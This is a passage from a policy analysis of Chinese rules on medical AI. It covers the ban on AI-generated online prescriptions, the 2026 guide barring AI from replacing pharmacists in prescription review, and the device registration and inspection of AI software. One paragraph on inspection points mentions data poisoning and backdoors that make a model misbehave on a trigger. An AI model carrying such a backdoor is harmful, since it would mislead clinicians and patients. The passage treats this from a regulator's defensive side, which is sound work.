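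**The model flags a dose.** The doctor prescribes valsartan, and the software warns that the dose looks too high. This is clearly allowed, since the doctor wrote the prescription and the software only gave a warning. Long Minghui, head of pharmacy at Hunan Cancer Hospital, considers it unrealistic to reject AI entirely and would limit it to supporting tasks such as screening and risk warnings (Zhang Chunxiang et al., 2026, *安全优先，网售处方药要守好“处方关”*). Long was discussing pharmacists' checks, but the same division of labour would work for doctors. If the software corrects the dose by itself, it has written part of the prescription, and the second case applies.

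### The consulting room

Article 21 applies only to online care, because the 2022 rules cover only care provided under the 2018 measures, mainly online repeat visits and family-doctor services. It does not cover a doctor who uses a model during an in-person visit.

Older rules still govern doctors on hospital wards. The Law on Doctors requires them to examine patients personally, and the Prescription Management Measures allow only doctors with prescribing rights to prescribe. Software therefore cannot prescribe on its own on a ward. But these rules do not mention automatic generation, so a ward doctor who signs a model's draft has an easier defence than a doctor who does the same online.

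An incident in Xuzhou, in Jiangsu province, shows how uncertain people are about the boundary. On 25 October 2026 a man surnamed Han took his grandmother to a hospital's cardiology clinic for high blood pressure. He told the doctor that she had high uric acid and was allergic to the family of drugs that includes amlodipine. The doctor then used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, to look up a drug on a phone. Han filmed this and posted the video.

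Han and the hospital disagree about what happened next. In *网友称医生用豆包开药，医院回应* (2026), Han told Huashang Daily that Doubao had approved the drug and the doctor was about to prescribe it, so he refused. The hospital said the doctor had been checking whether a new drug suited the patient, found that it did not, and prescribed nothing. According to the newspaper, the phone's screen showed the words "use with caution, avoid if possible", which fits the hospital's account somewhat better but does not settle the matter.

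On either account, the doctor was consulting a reference, as in the third case. Xiang Ling (2026), in *医生查豆包不必谈之色变，但需补上规则*, defends the practice by arguing that a search differs from the automatic generation that the 2022 rules forbid. The conclusion is reasonable, but those rules would not have applied to an in-person visit anyway. More usefully, Xiang proposes that hospitals specify which AI tools doctors may use and which answers they must verify, decide whether to tell patients about a search, and keep a record where necessary. At present, a family cannot easily tell whether a doctor is searching carefully or just following the AI's instructions.

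### Penalties and a case from Changsha

Article 21 carries no penalty of its own, so an authority that finds an AI-generated prescription has to match it to an offence in a higher-ranking rule. One possibility is the Prescription Management Measures, under which a doctor who prescribes in breach of the rules faces a warning or a suspension of six months to a year, and in serious cases can lose the licence to practise. Zhou counts the low legal rank of China's online-care rules among the system's main problems.

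Provinces have added their own enforcement measures. Fujian gives hospitals penalty points for bad practice and considers these points when it reviews their licences. Under Jiangxi's notice, market regulators punish pharmacies that sell without a prescription or commission prescriptions unlawfully, and health authorities punish internet-hospital doctors who prescribe without a consultation. For prescriptions written by AI, the province's health, drug and insurance departments share data and impose sanctions jointly.

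The closest reported enforcement case involved prescriptions issued by people rather than software. Zhang Chunxiang and colleagues report that in 2025 an internet hospital in Changsha County, Hunan, had staff who were not doctors log in to doctors' accounts and issue electronic prescriptions. Inspectors ordered the hospital to stop practising illegally and fined it.

The authority did not need a special rule on AI to act, and it could probably treat software in a doctor's account similarly. Finding the software would be harder, because the Changsha investigation began with a tip-off and a hospital that replaces its fake doctors with a program has fewer people who might report it.

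### Is the ban justified?

Supporters of the ban usually begin with accountability. Zhuang Yiqiang, a former secretary of the Chinese Hospital Association, told Global Times that if AI could generate prescriptions, it would be hard to decide who should answer for an accident. Fault is hard to show when a model that usually performs well makes a rare mistake, so it could be difficult to hold a hospital responsible for its software as the law does for staff who are at fault. When a named doctor is responsible, the patient and the inspector can examine that doctor's conduct, and the doctor can lose their licence.

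The argument from sales incentives best fits the history of the ban. A company that profits from medicines has a reason to make its model recommend them too readily. 上观新闻's *AI问诊荐药再到一键下单* (2026) examines services that take users from an AI consultation to a recommended medicine and a one-click order. Critics could object that the rules should target financial incentives directly, since the Changsha hospital issued sham prescriptions using human labour. Article 24 already forbids hospitals to link medical staff's income to sales of medicines, and it covers where staff send patients. But it does not cover how a company tunes its model, so requiring an independent doctor still closes a gap.

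Concerns about hallucination came later. Wu acknowledges that AI is already quite accurate, but warns that it can produce an opinion that looks reasonable but contains a fatal error. Wu was explaining why pharmacists must make the final check, but the same worry applies to prescribing. Wang Lixiang, a former head of a military hospital's emergency department, told Global Times that people without medical training describe their illnesses imprecisely, which makes a diagnosis by AI alone less relevant to the patient. This is consistent with Niu and colleagues' measurements of incomplete histories.

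Hallucination is a weaker argument for Article 21's wording than it seems, though, because the article still allows a model to suggest a wrong drug as long as the doctor makes the decision. The patient's safety then depends on the doctor noticing the mistake. Supporters can answer that choosing and entering the drug gives the doctor another chance to notice it. This probably helps with an odd dose, but it is less likely to help with valsartan, which looks like a normal choice unless the doctor asks whether the patient is pregnant.

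The simplest objection to the ban is that it makes care harder to access. 上观新闻 notes that AI services answer around the clock and ask follow-up questions, which helps people who cannot easily get to a doctor. If every refill needs a doctor, some patients will wait and others will run out of tablets. Xinhua describes how Ningbo First Hospital reduces the delay while keeping doctors involved. Patients with chronic diseases apply online for a renewal, a dedicated team of doctors handles the requests, and the medicine usually arrives the same day. A large city hospital can staff such a team more easily than a county hospital can, so the objection still has some force where doctors are scarcest.

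Fatigue can also cause errors, since a doctor who renews blood-pressure prescriptions all day enters nearly the same information each time. Banning software from drafting prescriptions could therefore cause some errors while preventing others. The software may still flag a wrong dose, which should catch many of these mistakes. Allowing drafts might not make doctors less tired, because a hospital can use the time saved to give them more prescriptions to handle.

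Critics can also say that the ban requires a doctor's signature but doesn't ensure that the doctor has thought about the prescription. Supporters would answer that the signature at least allows a careless doctor to be punished, but punishment usually comes after the patient has taken the medicine. Article 21 sets no minimum time for a consultation and no maximum number of prescriptions per doctor. The NMPA's 2026 guide for online pharmacies, by contrast, tells companies to keep the number of prescriptions a pharmacist reviews each day within reasonable limits. The NHC could set a similar limit for doctors who prescribe online, and the provincial platforms already collect the prescriptions needed to enforce it.

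## Pharmacist checks on prescriptions filled online

After a doctor signs a prescription online, a pharmacist must approve it before the pharmacy sends the medicine. This prescription review is the last chance for a trained person to catch a wrong drug or dose. On 25 May 2026, the NMPA published a guide that forbids businesses selling prescription medicines online from using AI to replace the pharmacist in this review. Online sales of all medicines passed 80 billion yuan in 2025, according to Zeng Yan's *全面筑牢网络购药安全防线* (2026), a commentary in People's Daily.

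### What the guide requires

Diagnosis must come first, then the prescription, then the purchase. Cisema's *China Tightens Compliance Expectations for Online Prescription Drug Sales* (2026), a consultancy's account of the guide, explains that companies must design their apps to keep consultation, prescribing, review and sale separate. Sellers may not display a medicine's package insert, the conditions it treats or its dosage until the review is complete. This makes it harder for customers to pick a drug first and then describe symptoms to match.

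Only licensed pharmacists, who have passed a national examination and registered, may review these prescriptions. Zhang Tieying's *线上购药不能打“擦边球”* (2026) closely follows the rule's wording in stating that neither staff in other posts nor AI may review them on the pharmacist's behalf. The pharmacist must refuse a prescription that is forged or altered, involves seriously irrational use, or is for a drug banned from online sale. Caixin's *China Tightens Rules on Online Prescription Drug Sales* (2026) adds that sellers must look more closely at off-label prescriptions and at large or repeated purchases from one account.

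In the blood-pressure case, the pharmacist would see the patient's age and sex, her diagnosis, and the two drugs. That is enough to catch a tablet marked "twice a day" by mistake, and it should prompt a question about pregnancy. But the pharmacist would not see last year's high potassium result, because prescriptions do not normally include blood test results.

The September 2025 draft recommended that a pharmacist review no more than 300 prescriptions a day, or one every 96 seconds in an eight-hour shift with no breaks. Caixin calls this one of the draft's most contentious provisions. The final guide requires only that daily volume stay within a "reasonable range" and that a company employ enough pharmacists for its workload. A flexible limit makes some sense, since a refill of one familiar tablet needs less thought than a prescription for six drugs, but it is much harder to enforce because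 an inspector must first establish what is reasonable.

Platforms that host other companies' pharmacies must check each seller's qualifications at least every six months, verify the institutions that supply electronic prescriptions, and monitor how sellers review those prescriptions. They should also block purchases that exceed a reasonable quantity. If a platform discovers a serious violation, it must stop serving the seller and report the case, according to City News Service's *New Guidelines Take Aim at Online Prescription Drug Sales*.

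The platforms' hardest task is to detect and block AI-generated prescriptions. A prescription that a model drafted and a doctor signed looks the same as one the doctor typed. A platform can look for signs such as identical wording or a signature seconds after the consultation began, but a careful doctor working from a template might produce those too. Article 21 of the 2022 supervision rules also leaves platforms unsure when a prescription counts as automatic.

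### Instant approvals and borrowed licences

The guide responds to pharmacies and platforms that had a prescription-checking step but did not actually check prescriptions. Workers' Daily's *线上买药“秒开方”？安全不能让位于速度* (July 2026), published seven weeks after the guide, describes users who tick a few boxes and receive a prescription from the system. On some platforms, only five seconds passed between uploading a prescription and completing payment, and no human pharmacist took part.

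Other sellers sent the medicine first and filled in the prescription later. Tang Chuanyan's *线上买药“秒开处方”用药安全底线不容失守* (2026) lists this practice alongside AI review and consultations that produced a prescription in ten seconds. Tang also mentions sleeping pills prescribed instantly under a minor's identity and an account that bought 180 tablets at once. A pharmacist who read these orders would have had obvious reasons to stop them, even without knowing more about the patient.

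A real check might turn away many requests for weight-loss drugs. City News Service found that buyers of mazdutide, a prescription injection, could get a digital prescription through a preset online consultation. Han Xiaodong, an obesity surgeon in Shanghai, told the outlet that roughly 60% to 70% of the enquiries the hospital receives about this class of drugs come from people for whom they are unsuitable. App users may differ from people who contact a hospital, but a pharmacy that approves nearly every such order is probably not checking much. Refusal rates would therefore be useful for regulators to collect.

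Some pharmacists lend their licence to a shop where they do not work. The shop displays the licence, but somebody else, or a program, approves the prescriptions. Prosecutors in Qingyun County, Shandong, looked for this in 2026 when they checked seven platforms and 51 local pharmacies that sell online. Procuratorate Daily's *线上买药不能“雾里看花”* (2026) reports that they found nine leads on violations. Four involved hidden problems, such as someone other than the displayed pharmacist doing the work.

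After the prosecutors pressed the responsible agencies to act, the share of sellers displaying their licences properly rose from 81% to 97%, and the share displaying prescription drugs properly rose from 85% to 98%. These figures measure the content of shops' web pages, not whether pharmacists now read prescriptions more carefully, which is harder to measure.

Inspectors are also scarce. People's Daily's *“幽灵药房”秒开处方药，线上售药乱象惹人忧* (2026) investigated "ghost pharmacies" in Linzhang County, Hebei, where officials confirmed 41 problem businesses registered in a single housing estate. Most of the county's offenders had never sold medicines and used the pharmacy name to sell health products, so the case is not mainly about prescriptions. But the county's three-person drug inspection team had issued more than 400 licences that year and missed the three-month deadline for checking some of the new businesses.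 A team that small is unlikely to have much time to study review logs.

### When a pharmacist only clicks "approve"

News reports differ on how much AI the guide allows. Sixth Tone's *China Tightens Online Pharmacy Rules on AI Use and Prescriptions* (2026) reports that platforms cannot use AI to review, approve or renew prescriptions. City News Service reports that the guide does not ban AI tools entirely, as long as licensed professionals remain responsible. The wording Zhang gives fits the second account better, because it forbids AI from carrying out the review in a person's place. A program that highlights a possible drug interaction does not do this.

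Wu Yiwen, the Wuhan University legal scholar, expects sellers to use AI as an aid and have a licensed pharmacist make the final decision. Wu told Wen that some platforms had used AI to process huge numbers of prescriptions and save on staff, which made the process fast but low in quality. The lawyer Jiang Yang argues that a perfunctory human check after AI screening is still a breach. If so, adding a pharmacist at the end of that process would not make it lawful.

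Jiang's reading seems right. If the law required only a pharmacist's name on the approval, lending a licence would satisfy it, and the guide is plainly meant to prevent that. The guide does not specify how long a pharmacist must look at a prescription, and an experienced pharmacist can approve a routine refill in a few seconds. A seller could point this out, but it would be a poor defence for someone who approves thousands of prescriptions a day and never disagrees with the software.

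Evidence that a pharmacist made only a token check would have to come from the seller's own records. Jiang told Wen that authorities will treat missing logs or an incomplete record of the review as a violation in itself. A log could record when the pharmacist opened the prescription, what the software flagged, and whether the pharmacist changed or refused anything. This would make a token check easier to prove than a doctor's careless approval of a model's draft, since the 2022 rules on online care do not require hospitals to keep the draft.

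### The guide's legal force

Sixth Tone points out that the guide is not formal law. The NMPA's general affairs department issued it, so it ranks below departmental rules and cannot create penalties. Beijing's drug regulator states in a similar document, its compliance manual for pharmacies (*北京市药品零售企业综合监管合规手册*), that the manual alone is not a basis for punishment.

The guide's language is nevertheless strict. Workers' Daily compared it with the 2025 draft and found that "encourage" and "suggest" had become "must not" and "shall" in many places. In practice, inspectors use the guide to decide what to look for, then have to match what they find to an older, binding rule. Huang Xiuxiang, a former pharmaceutical industry official in Hunan, told Chinese media that the guide complements existing laws and will help curb instant prescriptions and AI review.

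The Drug Administration Law ranks highest among those older rules. Its 2019 revision opened the way to online sales of most medicines, as Gu, You, Zheng and colleagues (2022) explain in *《药品网络销售监督管理办法》要点解读*, and required platforms to vet and supervise sellers. Under Article 131, a platform that fails to vet sellers, report violations or cut off offenders faces a fine of 200,000 to 2 million yuan, or up to 5 million in serious cases.

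The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Provisions for Supervision and Administration of Online Drug Sales* (2022), a departmental rule that ranks below the law, has been in force since December 2022. Article 10 assigns prescription review to legally qualified pharmacists "or other pharmaceutical technicians", whose number must suit the size of the business. Wu argues that the AI production lines already broke this article, which is a fair reading because software is neither a pharmacist nor a technician.

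The guide is stricter about staffing, however, than this higher-ranking rule. Article 10 allows a qualified technician without a pharmacist's licence to review prescriptions, but the guide does not. An inspector could cite the guide against a seller that relied on such a technician, but might struggle to impose a fine.

Xinjiang's drug regulator admits that licensed pharmacists cannot cover every rural pharmacy or every opening hour. According to its explanation of the region's 2025 staffing measures, pharmacies in most townships and villages may use pharmacists with other qualifications until the end of 2030, and these pharmacists count as licensed. The explanation concerns pharmacies in general and does not make clear whether these pharmacists may review online orders.

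### Hainan's double verification

Hainan's drug regulator built on the guide in July 2026 with its own notice on prescription medicines. The notice bans automatic prescribing by AI, sham consultations and prescriptions written after the sale, according to Li Mengyao's *海南全面规范处方药零售管理* (2026). It requires "double verification", in which a doctor issues the prescription and a pharmacist reviews it. Pharmacies may not work with internet hospitals with a record of prescribing violations, and the hospitals they work with must not prescribe at a first visit.

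A drug regulator has little direct power over doctors, so the ban on pharmacies working with offenders is a sensible way to influence them. An internet hospital that issues sham prescriptions would lose the pharmacies that fill them. Hainan also plans joint supervision with the health and insurance authorities, and will put repeat offenders on a public list of untrustworthy businesses.

A second check helps only if it can catch errors the first one missed. A pharmacist has different training from the prescriber and is more likely to notice a bad combination of drugs. But the checks would be weaker if a platform used the same model to draft and screen prescriptions, because an error in the draft might well pass the screening too.

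### AI review in hospitals

The NMPA restricts AI review by online sellers, while the NHC's November 2025 opinions on "AI + healthcare" promote it in hospitals and primary care. The two policies conflict less than they appear to, because "AI review" in hospitals usually means software that screens prescriptions and passes the doubtful ones to a pharmacist, which the NMPA's guide also seems to allow.

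The NHC's standard for hospitals, *医疗机构处方审核规范* (2018), makes the pharmacist primarily responsible for prescription review. It allows software to assist, but requires the pharmacist to manually review whatever the software flags or cannot check. Long Minghui, the hospital pharmacist from Hunan, takes the same position on online sales, telling Zhang Chunxiang and colleagues that a pharmacist must sign the final review so that someone is clearly responsible for every prescription.

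The two approaches are harder to reconcile when the software finds nothing wrong. The hospital standard requires pharmacists to check every item of a prescription, but requires manual review only for the parts that the software flags or cannot check. A busy hospital could take this as permission to let software clear the rest. If an online pharmacy did the same, Jiang would call it a violation. Under a stricter reading, a pharmacist looks at everything, which removes the conflict but means the software saves much less time.

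There are good reasons to trust hospitals with more automation. An online pharmacy earns money when a prescription passes review, whereas public hospitals have sold most medicines without a markup since 2017. The hospital standard also calls for systems that show pharmacists the patient's test results, medical history and allergies. A pharmacist using such a system could see the high potassium result and ask the doctor to change the prescription.

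These advantages do not make the software more accurate, and a hospital pharmacist can come to rely on it too heavily as well. The 2018 standard also seems to have been written for simpler programs. It requires a hospital to write or approve the rules in its review software, and those rules must have a clear clinical source. A hospital cannot inspect a language model the way it can inspect a rule against combining two drugs, so it would need to test the model on real prescriptions, including some that look normal but contain errors.

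An internet hospital falls under both systems. Under the 2018 measures, a pharmacist must approve its prescriptions before they take effect. If the hospital's own pharmacy sends the woman's tablets, that may be the only review. If a commercial online pharmacy fills the order, its licensed pharmacist must review the prescription again, probably with access to less of her record.

Primary care is the hardest case. The hospital standard applies to small clinics only as a reference, and a clinic without a pharmacist has nobody to make the final decision after the software screens a prescription. A pharmacist at a county hospital could make that decision remotely, which would keep the policy consistent with the NMPA's approach. Otherwise, the software would be the only check after the doctor's.

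## When medical AI must be registered as a device in China

The NMPA requires software to be tested before sale only if it is a medical device. That classification depends partly on the data the software processes, and much of what a language model reads doesn't qualify. For example, a company may need a certificate for a program that measures a spot on a lung scan, but not for one that suggests a drug after reading a patient's typed complaint.

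### Device or not

The current test dates from July 2021, when the NMPA issued principles for classifying AI medical software. The principles define it as standalone software that processes "medical device data" and uses AI to achieve a medical purpose (translated in Mok, 2021, *Guiding Principles for Classifying and Defining Artificial Intelligence Medical Software Products*). Medical device data means objective data that a medical device generates for medical use and, in special cases, objective data from ordinary equipment, such as a camera photograph of a rash.

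Under China's classification principles for AI medical software, software is a device if its core function is to process, measure, model or analyse medical device data and the result serves a medical purpose. It is not a device if it works on other information, such as patients' accounts of their symptoms or the conclusions of test reports. Whether the purpose is medical depends mainly on the product's intended use.

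In the blood-pressure case, the words "a bit high lately" are a complaint, so a model that proposes valsartan from those words alone probably falls outside the device rules. If the app draws readings from a connected home monitor, the model is analysing data from a medical device and the rules probably apply. Last year's potassium result is harder to classify. A laboratory analyser produced the number, but the model reads it in a report, and a bare number is arguably not a "conclusion". The software's status may therefore change when a hospital connects one more data field, and the vendor might not know about the change.

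The NMPA's 2019 review points for deep-learning decision support, *深度学习辅助决策医疗器械软件审评要点*, cover software that uses medical device data alone or together with other data, so adding other data does not exempt software from regulation as a device.

The woman's risk from valsartan is the same whether the model started from a monitor or from her own description, which is less reliable. The boundary made more sense in 2021, when medical AI mostly read images and patients typed their complaints into simple questionnaires. It is still practical, because a device regulator that covered every program giving advice about symptoms would soon have to review search engines too.

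### Class II or class III

China sorts devices into three classes by risk. Provincial regulators can approve class II devices, while class III devices, the riskiest, need approval from the NMPA. Certificates last five years, and holders must apply for renewal at least six months before expiry, according to a draft prospectus filed in Hong Kong in February 2026.

According to Cisema, the device class of AI software depends on its intended use and how mature its algorithm is. An algorithm has low maturity if nobody has yet marketed it for that medical use or if its safety and effectiveness have not been fully confirmed.

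| | Gives advice for a clinical decision | Only processes or measures data |
|---|---|---|
| Low-maturity algorithm | Class III | Class II |
| Mature algorithm | Class in the existing device catalogue | Class in the existing device catalogue |

Under the principles, advice includes identifying a lesion, judging its nature, guiding medication and planning treatment. A language model that recommended valsartan from monitor readings would therefore belong in class III, unlike a program that only averaged the readings by week. Cisema gives a real example of the lower class: standalone ultrasound software that optimises the workflow, for instance by locating the standard view.

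Until 2021 the NMPA put all AI software in class III. Class II approvals began after this changed. *Approval of AI-Based Medical Devices in China From 2020 to 2025* (Zhang and Yan, 2026) reports none in 2020 or 2021, three out of 26 approvals in 2022, and seven out of 20 in the first half of 2025.

Makers now have a reason to describe a product as a measuring tool. A program that only reports a nodule's diameter gives no advice, even though a doctor may decide to operate because of it. The NMPA's naming guidance, *医用软件通用名称命名指导原则*, makes such claims easier to spot because a product's name should convey its function and, where relevant, the body part and type of data. A hospital can tell what it is buying from a name like "Pulmonary nodule CT image auxiliary detection software". A general medical chatbot has no fixed body part or type of data to include in its name.

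### What the maker has to file

The main requirements for AI devices come from a March 2022 review guideline, which, according to Cisema, covers class II and class III products. Makers must explain where their data came from, how they cleaned and labelled it, and how they split it into training, tuning and test sets. The test data must be separate from the training data, because the software could otherwise score well by memorising cases.

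Someone also has to decide the right answer for each case. For scans, doctors usually mark the images, others review the marks, and a third group settles disagreements. Beijing's 2023 draft inspection guide, *北京市人工智能医疗器械生产质量管理规范检查指南*, bars one person from holding more than one of these roles. A 2022 national industry standard adds requirements for documenting a dataset and judging its quality, as *行业标准《人工智能医疗器械 质量要求和评价 第2部分: 数据集通用要求》解析* describes.

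The maker then reports how well the software performs, often as two percentages. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the software clears:

- sensitivity = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)
- specificity = true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives)

Suppose a test set has 200 scans with a nodule and 800 without. If the software flags 184 of the scans with a nodule, its sensitivity is 92%. If it clears 720 of the scans without one, its specificity is 90%, and the other 80 are false alarms. A reviewer can compare those figures with another product's or a radiologist's, provided the test cases are similar.

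Such figures hold only for conditions like those of the test. Makers of nodule software therefore have to state which patients, settings, scanners and scan settings it suits, and the range of nodule sizes it can detect. This requirement reflects one of the three main concerns in the 2019 review points, that an algorithm may fail on patients or equipment unlike those in its training data. The other two are data quality and the risks in clinical use.

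In addition to these tests, a device needs a clinical evaluation unless it is exempt. The maker can run a clinical trial or compare the product with a similar one already on the market. Zhang and Yan found that 116 of 123 class III devices had been tested in a clinical trial, compared with two of 31 class II devices. Twenty-one of the class II devices were exempt from clinical evaluation. Zhang and Yan think the evidence for these lower-risk products may be too thin and want clearer criteria for exemption.

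The NMPA's review points for AI in MRI scanners, *磁共振成像系统人工智能软件功能审评要点*, are not compulsory, and an applicant may prove compliance another way if it files detailed research. Much of the agency's technical guidance contains similar language. A company with a text-generating model could therefore propose its own tests, though it would have to persuade reviewers that the tests are meaningful.

### Why text is harder to test

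A scan in the test set either contains a nodule or doesn't, even if doctors sometimes disagree about which. The woman's request for more tablets, however, has several acceptable answers. A good model might ask for her actual readings, ask about pregnancy, or send her to a clinic. A bad answer might name a reasonable drug at the wrong dose. Evaluators must define a positive before they can calculate sensitivity, and two competent doctors could choose different criteria.

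Omissions make the counting even harder. A test of a nodule detector automatically records a missed nodule as a false negative, but a test of a conversational model records a missing question about pregnancy only if the test's designers thought to check for it. Niu and colleagues checked for such omissions, but they relied on an AI evaluator to count them, so a regulator using the same method would have to test the evaluator too.

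The inputs are also much more varied. A maker can restrict its nodule software to certain scanners and slice thicknesses, but it cannot list every way a patient might describe a headache. The same words may also produce different answers each time if the model chooses its output partly at random. Running each test case many times would measure this variation, at extra expense, but would not cover untested phrases.

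A company that builds a medical product on somebody else's language model usually can't say where the model's training text came from, whereas the maker of a nodule detector can name the hospitals that supplied its scans. The company can document the medical data it added and test the finished product, but the results may be unreliable if the test questions were already in the original training text. *LiveMedBench* tries to avoid this problem.

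A maker could still register a language model by claiming one narrow function, such as warning about drugs that raise potassium. A tester could then count correct warnings and false alarms, much as with nodules. But the model would keep its other abilities, so unless the maker blocks other uses, a doctor could ask about chest pain in a product that the NMPA reviewed only for potassium warnings.

### When the model changes

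Under the 2022 guideline, a change to the algorithm normally counts as a major update, and the maker must have it registered before release. Retraining on new data counts as major if it produces a statistically significant change in measured performance from the registered version. The maker handles smaller updates through its own quality system. The guideline also bars software from learning from its users and applying what it learns before the maker has validated the change.

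This arrangement is sensible for a detector with two or three main performance figures, but it suits a language model badly. A retrained model could become better at dosing and worse at asking about pregnancy while its average score stayed the same, so the update would look minor. The maker would need to test each important ability separately, and would probably have to agree on the list of abilities with reviewers at the first registration.

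The other problem is that developers release new language models every few months, and replacing one with the next would almost certainly be a major update. The European Chamber, which represents European companies in China, has warned that patients may wait for devices whose software has had critical updates, though it credits the 2022 guidelines with making first registrations much smoother. A maker can avoid the wait by keeping the old model, which protects patients from unexpected changes but leaves them with known faults for longer.

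The NMPA has since shortened the wait for review of some products. Its 2025 support measures, *关于发布优化全生命周期监管支持高端医疗器械创新发展有关举措的公告*, let innovative high-end devices use the special innovation procedure for changes as well as first registrations. The standard of evidence remains the same, and routine products do not benefit.

Zhang Jiannan, Li Yingying and colleagues (2022), in *人工智能独立医用软件监管研究*, identified weaknesses in the management of algorithm changes, quality control and the tracing of safety problems. They considered supervision after sale the area most in need of improvement. Zhang and Yan found no safety recalls among the devices they studied, but this does not prove that the products caused no harm. They suggest that China's late start and limited public data may explain the absence of recalls.

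### What the NMPA has registered

Zhang and Yan counted 154 approvals of AI devices up to the end of June 2025, 123 of them in class III. Of the 154, 96 used CT scans. The others used X-rays, MRI, heart tracings, endoscopy, eye photographs, microscope images, ultrasound or sleep recordings. None relied on text or was meant for patients to use directly. Nodule detectors were the most common product, with 14 approvals.

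The NMPA's own count is more than 110 class III products by October 2025, but it covers only standalone software based on deep learning. Li Baojin (2026) reports this figure in *多款产品获市场准入 AI医疗器械商业化提速* and notes that the products handle nine types of data, including CT, X-ray and eye images. *人工智能医疗器械应用及发展研究报告* (2026), a report by the industry association APACMed and Tsinghua University, gives a third count of about 142 devices by September 2025. The totals differ at least partly because they include different things. Zhang and Yan, for example, also counted class II devices, AI built into hardware and major changes to existing products.

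The 2026 approvals Li describes continue the pattern. They include software that reads cervical cells, sorts stomach endoscopy images and helps analyse chromosomes, as well as surgical navigation equipment and an orthopaedic robot.

United Imaging Intelligence, a Shanghai company, has software that looks for several diseases in a chest CT scan. It is the first device based on a medical large model to enter the NMPA's innovation channel. The agency admitted 104 of 457 applications in 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *A total of 457 applications for special approval of innovative medical devices* (2026). Admission brings closer guidance from reviewers, but it is not an approval. "Large model" describes how the software works, and its declared task is still to help diagnose disease from images.

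On this evidence, the NMPA has probably not registered any text-generating model for diagnosis. Zhang and Yan's survey lists none up to June 2025, and Li mentions none in the year after. Both could have missed one. Zhang and Yan searched the registration records for terms such as "deep learning", so they might not have found a product whose record didn't use those terms. But Chinese device companies are quick to announce that they are the first in a category, so a company that had registered the first diagnostic chatbot would probably have publicized it.

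Li reports that "digital doctors" from Shukun, a company with 19 class III certificates, have started "licensed" work at two hospitals. This claim calls for caution because Li doesn't identify the licence. Shukun's platform also offers more than a hundred applications, far more than 19 product-specific certificates would normally cover.

### New rules and inspections

Li also writes that the NMPA has issued new rules on medical large models to guide the industry on product review, daily compliance and marketing, but doesn't name the rules or describe what they require. This is weak evidence that text-generating models have their own route to approval. The 2021 principles and the 2022 guideline remain the best indication of how the agency would treat such a model.

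The industry standard YY/T 1833.5-2024 is more specific. It covers pretrained models, which developers train on broad data before anyone adapts them to a particular task. The APACMed report describes it as a published standard that sets quality requirements and evaluation methods for models including large language models, but the report's footnote cites the draft for comment. Either way, the "T" marks it as a recommended standard.

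On 1 November 2026 the NMPA brought in new guidance for inspecting how companies produce standalone medical software, replacing a version from 2020. China News Service's *国家药监局印发《医疗器械生产质量管理规范独立软件检查指导原则》* (2026) reports that the guidance has 203 items, of which 41 are key, 94 major and 68 general. Inspectors use it when a company applies for a production licence and when they visit after its product has gone on sale.

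Nine days later the NMPA's inspection centre published a supplement for AI, the *Inspection Points for AI Medical Devices*. The centre had released a draft on 8 October and taken comments until 28 October (*核查中心公开征求《人工智能医疗器械检查要点（征求意见稿）》意见*, 2026), less than two weeks before it published the final version. The points cover standalone AI software and AI components inside other devices. They are guidance for inspectors and companies, and the centre plans to revise them as the technology and rules change.

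*《人工智能医疗器械检查要点》发布* (2026) summarises what inspectors should check, from the analysis of needs through data collection, cleaning and labelling to the training of the algorithm. Inspectors emphasise security as well as accuracy. They look for controls against data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data, and backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it meets a particular trigger. They also check for protection against model theft and information leaks. A company must keep its quality system working even when it outsources the software's development, production or testing.

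That last requirement matters for products built on another company's language model. A device maker that commissioned part of the development can't just refer questions to the supplier. It is less clear whether downloading a free model counts as commissioning, because the maker has no contract that would let it ask about the training data. An inspector could still ask how the maker checked the download for backdoors, and no current method reliably finds them all.

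The first national standard for AI devices, GB/T 47941.1-2026, arrived at about the same time and is a recommended standard. CFi.CN's *AI医疗迈入合规量产时代* (2026) reported its publication in October and gives its title as quality requirements and evaluation for AI medical devices. An older industry series, YY/T 1833, has the same title, and its first part defines 158 terms, according to *行业标准《人工智能医疗器械 质量要求和评价 第1部分: 术语》解析*. If the national series follows the same order, its first part also sets vocabulary. That would help makers and reviewers use terms such as "test set" in the same way, but it would not set how accurate a product has to be.

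More parts may follow. According to GMT8 Press' *The General Administration of Market Supervision has approved the establishment* (2026), the State Administration for Market Regulation approved a national working group on standards for smart medical devices in May 2026. The NMPA manages the group, which covers AI.

### A general model with no medical claim

All these controls apply only once somebody declares a product to be a device or the NMPA finds that it is one. A hospital can also install a general language model whose developer makes no medical claim. That developer needs no device certificate, files no clinical evidence and is not subject to device inspections. According to the APACMed report, a medical model that is offered to the public and is also a device faces "double compliance", meaning both NMPA review and filing with the CAC. Without the device claim, it needs only the CAC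 filing.

The State Council's device regulation forbids hospitals to use devices that lack a required registration, and a company that sells an unregistered class II or III device can face a fine of 15 to 30 times the value of the goods. To enforce either rule, an authority would first have to show that the software is a device. The product's label would not settle this, because under the 2021 principles, classification also depends on the software's core function. Suppose a company sells a "record-writing assistant" with a side panel that reads heart tracings and suggests diagnoses. An inspector could argue that the panel is a device, but that argument mostly fails if the panel instead works only from the doctor's typed notes.

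Responsibility is harder to assign when the hospital itself supplies the medical purpose. An information department might download a general model whose developer claimed no medical use, connect it to the laboratory system and instruct it to recommend drugs. The device regulation allows qualified hospitals to make certain diagnostic reagents for their own use when no equivalent is on the market, but it has no similar provision for software. This could mean that such software needs registration like any other device, but one could also argue that registration is for products that someone places on the market, and the hospital has sold nothing. The NMPA could remove much of the doubt by saying who counts as the maker of an adapted model.

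For now, rules about doctors provide most of the protection. A draft security guide for AI in health care, which a national standards committee released in June 2026, also keeps physicians as the decision-makers, according to LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026). This is reasonable, but it gives physicians no measurements of the AI they are using. A radiologist with a registered nodule detector can look up which patients and scanners it suits, but a doctor who uses an unregistered general model to prescribe may have no comparable information, even though the model can suggest any drug in the pharmacy.

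The cost of a trial also gives companies a reason to keep a product's purpose vague, though the prospect of payment gives them some reason to register it. Wang Xiaomei, who runs the company behind the cervical-cell software, told Li that only fully compliant products will have an advantage in routine hospital use, though Wang has an obvious interest in saying so. The company hopes its certificate will let hospitals charge for each case under new insurance pricing for pathology. This incentive is weaker for a text assistant, which a hospital may buy to save its doctors' time without billing patients separately.

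## Rules for generative AI services that answer health questions

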